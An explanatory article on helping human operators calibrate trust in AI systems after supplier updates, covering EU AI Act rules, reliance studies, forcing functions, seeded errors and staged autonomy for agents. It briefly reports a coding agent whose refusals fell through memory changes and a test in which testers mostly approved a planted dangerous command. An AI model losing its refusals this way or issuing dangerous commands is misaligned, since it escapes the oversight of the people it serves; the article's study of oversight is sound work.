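In the EU, a supplier's update to a model could count as a substantial modification of every high-risk system built on it. Each provider would have to work out whether the update affects its own system's compliance, often with little information about what the supplier changed.

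The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and a company that modifies one heavily enough can take on a provider's duties. The underlying test in the EU's guidelines is whether the change substantially alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the guidelines use the computing power spent on the modification as an indicator. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* argues that some changes need little computing power but greatly alter a model's behaviour and risks. The memory experiments support this objection, since the coding agent's refusals fell by 45 percentage points without retraining. However, a lawyer could argue that the memory belongs to the system around the model, in which case the rules for modifying models may not cover it.

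How often a company can afford to reassess an updated model depends on how rare a failure it has to rule out. At $4 a check, as in the invoice example, 300 new trials cost $1,200, which a company could pay every month. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs would cost about $120,000 each time.

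## What helps operators match their trust to a changing system?

Retesting gives a company a failure rate for the new version of a system, but the operator still has to decide whether to follow each output. Researchers have tried to help with prompts, compulsory pauses, adjustable outputs and notices about updates. Most of these make people rely on a system more, or less, whether its outputs are good or bad. Helping people tell the good outputs from the bad ones is much harder, and operators need that skill when an update changes where the system makes errors.

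### Following good outputs and overruling bad ones

The usual target is appropriate reliance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) describes this as following an AI when it is right and your own judgement when it is wrong. Checking for it means measuring both the share of right outputs a person follows and the share of wrong outputs they follow.

Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right. Each output she rejects costs $4 to redo, and each error she accepts costs $20. The supplier then adds a label reading "new, improved model" without changing the model.

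| | Without the label | With the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right outputs she follows | 90% (810 of 900) | 96% (864 of 900) |
| Wrong outputs she follows | 50% (50 of 100) | 68% (68 of 100) |
| Correct decisions | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| Cost of redone work and missed errors | $1,560 | $1,632 |

With the label, more of her decisions are correct, yet she loses $72, because the extra errors she accepts cost more than the redone work she saves. She is also no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. A standard measure of that ability, called sensitivity, is

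$$d' = z(\text{share of right outputs followed}) - z(\text{share of wrong outputs followed})$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Here $d'$ is 1.28 with or without the label. Anything that only raises trust improves one rate and worsens the other in this way, and anything that only lowers trust does the reverse.

Many studies can't detect this trade-off. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covers 65 papers from 2012 to mid-2022. About 40% measured only what people said or believed about the system. Fewer than half recorded what people did, with 26% measuring only that and 20% measuring both. One definition in the review equates appropriate trust with the share of correct final decisions, and the label succeeds by that definition.

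*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* asked people whether their trust matched the system's performance, but did not measure that performance. An operator who hadn't noticed that the system got worse overnight would give the same answer as the day before.

Bo and colleagues did measure both kinds of mistake. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and two photographs of jars full of chickpeas or jellybeans to count by eye. People answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it wrong, and answered again. One group was reminded to verify the advice, another saw the words the model was least certain of highlighted, and a third had to work out the recommended answer from the model's reasoning.

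These changes reduced over-reliance, but mostly because people followed less advice overall, including good advice. Only the reminder improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Making people work out the answer helped them stick to their own judgement when it was better, but it took them significantly longer. In some conditions, people also gained more confidence after choosing wrongly between the advice and their own answer than after choosing well, so an operator's growing confidence is weak evidence that she is relying on the advice appropriately.

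### Prompts when trust and reliability diverge

People can easily stop noticing a permanent warning, so some researchers show one only when a person seems to be relying on the system too much. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, infer this from whether the person hands a task to the system or does it herself. If she hands it over, she presumably expects the system to do better than she would, so she is over-trusting it if its chance of success is lower than hers. She is under-trusting it if she does the task herself when the system would do better.

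Okamura and Yamada had 116 people use a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. The researchers designed the pictures so that participants would get more than 75% right on their own. An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

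A prompt appeared when someone chose the drone in bad weather after doing so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the prompt was a red warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

People who got no prompts kept relying on the drone in bad weather, even though the indicator showed that it had become unreliable. Prompts changed people's choices, but only one of the four kinds led to significantly higher sensitivity than no prompts, so support for any particular design is modest. The indicator's failure to stop people from relying on the drone may be the more useful finding, since many products display reliability the same way.

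Selective prompts also save effort. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* reports that having to monitor such information continually can increase people's workload. A later method called Pred-RC decides when to show a confidence display by predicting how it would affect a person's reliance.

But the method only works if someone knows how reliable the system is. Okamura and Yamada knew because they controlled the weather and the drone, but after an update, nobody may know. Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time, and an update cuts the system's accuracy from 90% to 70%. A monitor still set to 90% won't prompt her when she follows the system. When she sensibly does the work herself, it will class this as under-trust and prompt her to go back to the system.

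*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) tested a chatbot that monitors its users' trust. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial and legal tasks. The software kept one score for the system's trustworthiness and another for the user's trust, and displayed a message when they differed by more than a threshold. The logs, which covered 144 steps, contained evidence of three faults in the software's design.

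The system's score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge benchmark. Users' scores started between 0.54 and 0.75, so the software classed all 15 as under-trusting before they had seen any answers. It showed such users a message saying that the system performs well in general and that they could rely on it. If the supplier released a model with a higher benchmark score, this would get worse, however well the new model did on legal work.

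The thresholds didn't work as intended either. Ding and colleagues had made the software most sensitive for legal tasks, which they considered riskiest, but it would have intervened in a larger share of financial steps (82%) than legal ones (64%). Across all tasks, it would have intervened in 72% of steps, which is too often for a warning meant to be selective.

The third fault was that the software prescribed explanations for over-trusting users. Explanations narrowed the gap between the scores in only one of four cases, while correcting the system's answer narrowed it in all six. The comparison reveals little about people, though, because a researcher entered each correction as evidence in the system's favour. The software's standard warning had almost no effect on its own, leaving users' trust scores unchanged in 21 of 26 over-trusting steps.

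### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty decisions. The equivalent for AI advice is a cognitive forcing function, such as making people commit to an answer before they see the system's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that forcing functions have reduced over-reliance on AI advice more reliably than explanations have, at least in one-off decisions. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

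Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested a related idea by giving people information about the situation before any advice. Participants commanded a mission to land a probe on Mars and decided whether to go ahead with a proposed trajectory. Some first saw the navigation satellites' positions, the dust storms and the required entry angle, and judged whether conditions were safe. Others went straight to charts of the trajectory.

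In the version with 90 participants and an AI that was right 60% of the time, people with the background information agreed with the AI less often when it was wrong (falling towards 40%, where the ideal is zero) and more often when it was right (rising towards 100%). The difference in agreement over all cases was not statistically significant, but the direction is encouraging, because a measure that only lowered trust would have lowered both rates.

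Everyone in the experiment, with or without background information, made a decision before seeing the AI's, so the improvement came from the information rather than from committing first. The AI failed only in certain weather, which the background information let people see. A display that omits the conditions under which a system fails might help much less.

People with the information reported more effort and mental demand. Some participants also had to rate each chart of the trajectory as good, bad or "maybe". This tended to make the task more frustrating without a statistically significant gain. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off in earlier research: people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome.

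Judging a case first is especially useful after an update, because the operator doesn't need to know where the new version makes its errors. But if each judgement takes three minutes, doing this for 200 cases a day would take ten hours. She could instead judge 20 cases chosen at random, which would take one hour, and count how often she and the system disagree. If they normally disagree on 10% of cases, the chance of six or more disagreements in 20 is only about 1%, so six on the day after an update would be a good reason to investigate, even before she knows who was right.

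An operator's own judgement has to be good enough to be worth consulting. Mehrotra and colleagues describe an experiment in which forcing functions reduced over-reliance, but people working with the AI still did worse than the AI alone. If a system has become much better than its operator, many of the disagreements between them will be the operator's mistakes.

### Letting people adjust the output

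People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to predict students' percentiles on a mathematics test. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

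How much people could adjust a model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move them by up to 10 percentiles and 68% when they could move them by only 2. At best, a 2-percentile adjustment can reduce the average error from 17.5 to 15.5 percentiles. People seem to have cared more about having some say in the result than about being able to correct it.

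Greater use of the model helped in these experiments because it forecast better than most participants. Nobody tested whether people would also choose an adjustable model that was worse than they were, but nothing in the mechanism would prevent it. Dietvorst and colleagues also report that being able to adjust forecasts kept people from losing confidence in the model after it made errors. This helps when the model is stable, but after a bad update it could lead operators to discount errors that may be their only warning.

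More freedom to adjust can also reduce accuracy. When people could change half of a model's forecasts about airline traffic by any amount, 77% chose to use the model, but their forecasts were no better on average than those of people who couldn't change any. A tight limit on adjustments stops users from making a good model's forecasts much worse, but it would also prevent an operator from fixing a bad model's mistakes, so she needs to be able to reject an output entirely.

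Correcting a system's mistakes can lower people's trust in it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked people to review a program that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Those who redrew the boxes thought the program was less accurate, and trusted it less, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Whether people believed the program was learning from them made no significant difference. Perhaps redrawing a box makes an error more memorable. People who adjust a forecast may not lose trust in the same way, because they usually can't see yet whether it is wrong.

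Honeycutt and colleagues found no such loss of trust when people adjusted a list of words that indicated a text's topic, where the right answer is partly a matter of opinion. Although the accuracy of both programs was constant, people thought the photograph program was getting less accurate over time and the text program more accurate. Operators therefore need to check their sense that a system has improved or declined against a count of its errors.

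### Notices of what an update changed

Operators can't adjust to an update they don't know about, so suppliers should at least announce it, though an announcement alone may not be enough. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after updates that made it worse. It also cites research in which telling users that a model had been updated helped to restore their trust after failures. A notice that doesn't show that the fault is gone may therefore restore trust without good reason, as a "new, improved model" label can.

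Operators especially need to be told about small changes. The review *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* reports that people respond more to moderate or large differences in reliability than to small ones. The drone's fall from 90% to 50% was far larger than the change from a typical update.

A useful update notice would identify the cases operators should treat differently, because new errors in familiar cases can surprise them, as Bansal and colleagues found. The experiments in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* tested updated models on individual users' own histories, and an employer could run similar tests before switching versions.

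Suppose the old and new versions of a system both process 500 invoices that the operator has already handled. The old version gets 480 right and the new one gets 488, so the supplier can truthfully say that accuracy rose from 96% to 97.6%. But the new version fixes 14 old errors and makes 6 new ones, 5 of them on credit notes, which the operator has learned to accept without checking. Telling her to check credit notes again would help her more than giving her both percentages.

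Such a test requires past cases with known answers, and its advice is only as reliable as the sample. A sample of six new errors might miss a rarer problem. Suppliers also have less reason than employers to write notices that make people warier. Mehrotra and colleagues found that most industry design guidelines aim to build users' trust, and that only Google's discussed matching that trust to what the system can do.

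### Planted errors that test the supervisor

None of these measures shows an employer how many errors the operator misses. The employer can estimate that number by planting known errors among the system's real outputs, a technique called seeding. If the operator catches 13 of 20 seeded errors, her catch rate is 65%. If she also catches 8 real errors over the same period, about 8 / 0.65, or 12, probably occurred, and she missed about 4.

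The calculation assumes that real errors are as hard to spot as seeded ones, but someone who invents errors for a test may well make them too obvious. If the operator catches only 40% of real errors, the 8 she caught mean that 20 occurred and she missed 12. An update can also make this assumption false, because seeds that copy the old version's errors don't show whether she notices the new version's. The best seeds are real errors that audits have found in the current version.

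Twenty seeds also give only a rough estimate. Her true catch rate could plausibly be between 43% and 82%, so there could be about 10 to 18 real errors.

Planting errors in a system's outputs measures how often an operator accepts bad outputs, but not how often she rejects good ones. An operator who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so someone has to examine a sample of the outputs she rejected and count the good ones. This review also provides evidence that operators normally never see about whether the advice they overruled was right.

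Planted errors also distort her impression of the system. Suppose 20 errors are planted among 1,000 outputs that already contain 12 real ones. If she catches 21 errors in all, that would suggest an error rate of at least 2%, when the real rate is 1.2%. The employer should tell her promptly which errors were planted, and must stop any she missed from being passed on.

Anthropic's test of its coding agent was in effect a seeding test, since it measured how many testers caught a planted dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The *CRiDiT* experiment also used planted faults, but its main result is about trust scores, which did not change after 16 of 25 faults. Those scores depended mostly on whether people accepted an answer. A score could stay the same because someone missed the fault or because they noticed it and considered it minor, so the result does not show how many faults people caught.

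### Autonomy in stages

An employer can also limit the damage from misplaced trust by restricting what a system may do until it has a good record. An invoice agent might begin by drafting payments for a person to send, then send small ones itself, and later larger ones. It moves up a stage after enough error-free audited outputs and moves down after failures. It also moves down after an update, because its record comes from the previous version.

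The case for this arrangement rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. Once the agent is acting alone, the employer audits a random share $s$ of its outputs. If an audit recognises a fraction $c$ of the errors it examines, the average number of errors that occur up to and including the first one found is

$$\frac{1}{s \times c}.$$

If an employer audits 5% of outputs and catches every error in them, the system will have made about 20 errors by the time the employer finds one. With the 65% catch rate above, it will have made about 31. These counts don't depend on the system's error rate, but a worse system reaches them sooner. At 200 actions a day, 20 errors take two days at an error rate of 5% and ten days at 1%. The employer should therefore choose the audit share based on how many errors of this kind it could tolerate. For large payments the answer may be none, in which case the agent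 shouldn't make those payments alone.

Operators who withdraw autonomy after a single error would often restrict a system that is performing acceptably. An agent with an acceptable error rate of 0.5% has about a 39% chance of at least one error in 100 audited outputs, but only a 9% chance of two or more. If its error rate has risen to 5%, the chance of two or more is 96%. Waiting for a second error therefore makes sense when errors do little harm, but one severe failure is enough reason to withdraw autonomy.

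When updates are frequent, staging takes up much of a system's working time. An agent that handles 20 invoices a day needs fifteen working days to produce the 299 correct outputs in a row that show an error rate below 1%. If its supplier replaced the model every month, the agent would spend most of its time on probation. The employer could shorten the probation by still counting old results for work the update couldn't have affected.

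An agent that does well at one stage may not do well at the next, because the early tasks are usually easier and less is at stake. Returning to human approval doesn't protect anyone if the person approves everything, as most of the testers did with the dangerous command. An employer that moves an agent down a stage should therefore plant some errors at that stage too.

### What holds up outside the laboratory

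Most of this evidence comes from short experiments with people with no experience of the job. In the review by Mehrotra and colleagues, about two thirds of the user studies recruited non-experts. A third measured trust only once, so they couldn't show whether trust changed when the system did. Apart from studies of automated driving, which used licensed drivers, only three experiments recruited experts. About 78% of the studies included some risk, but it was usually the loss of points or a small bonus.

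The results were mixed even under these conditions. Several methods brought people's trust closer to a system's reliability without making the person and the system more accurate together. The review's examples include Zhang and colleagues' experiment with displayed confidence, in which people with better-calibrated trust made no better predictions.

The few tests closer to real work had mixed results. Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which a plain warning reduced students' reliance on wrong answers from a language model, although a similar warning had almost no effect in the *CRiDiT* sessions. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which none of three forcing functions reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations. Forcing functions work by making people think, and they failed particularly with people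 who don't much enjoy thinking hard.

Training has somewhat better support. In two of the reviewed studies, teams trained to calibrate their trust reported that it held up better over time. One of these courses stressed the system's shortcomings. Updates can change those shortcomings, so the employer would have to revise such a course with each new version.
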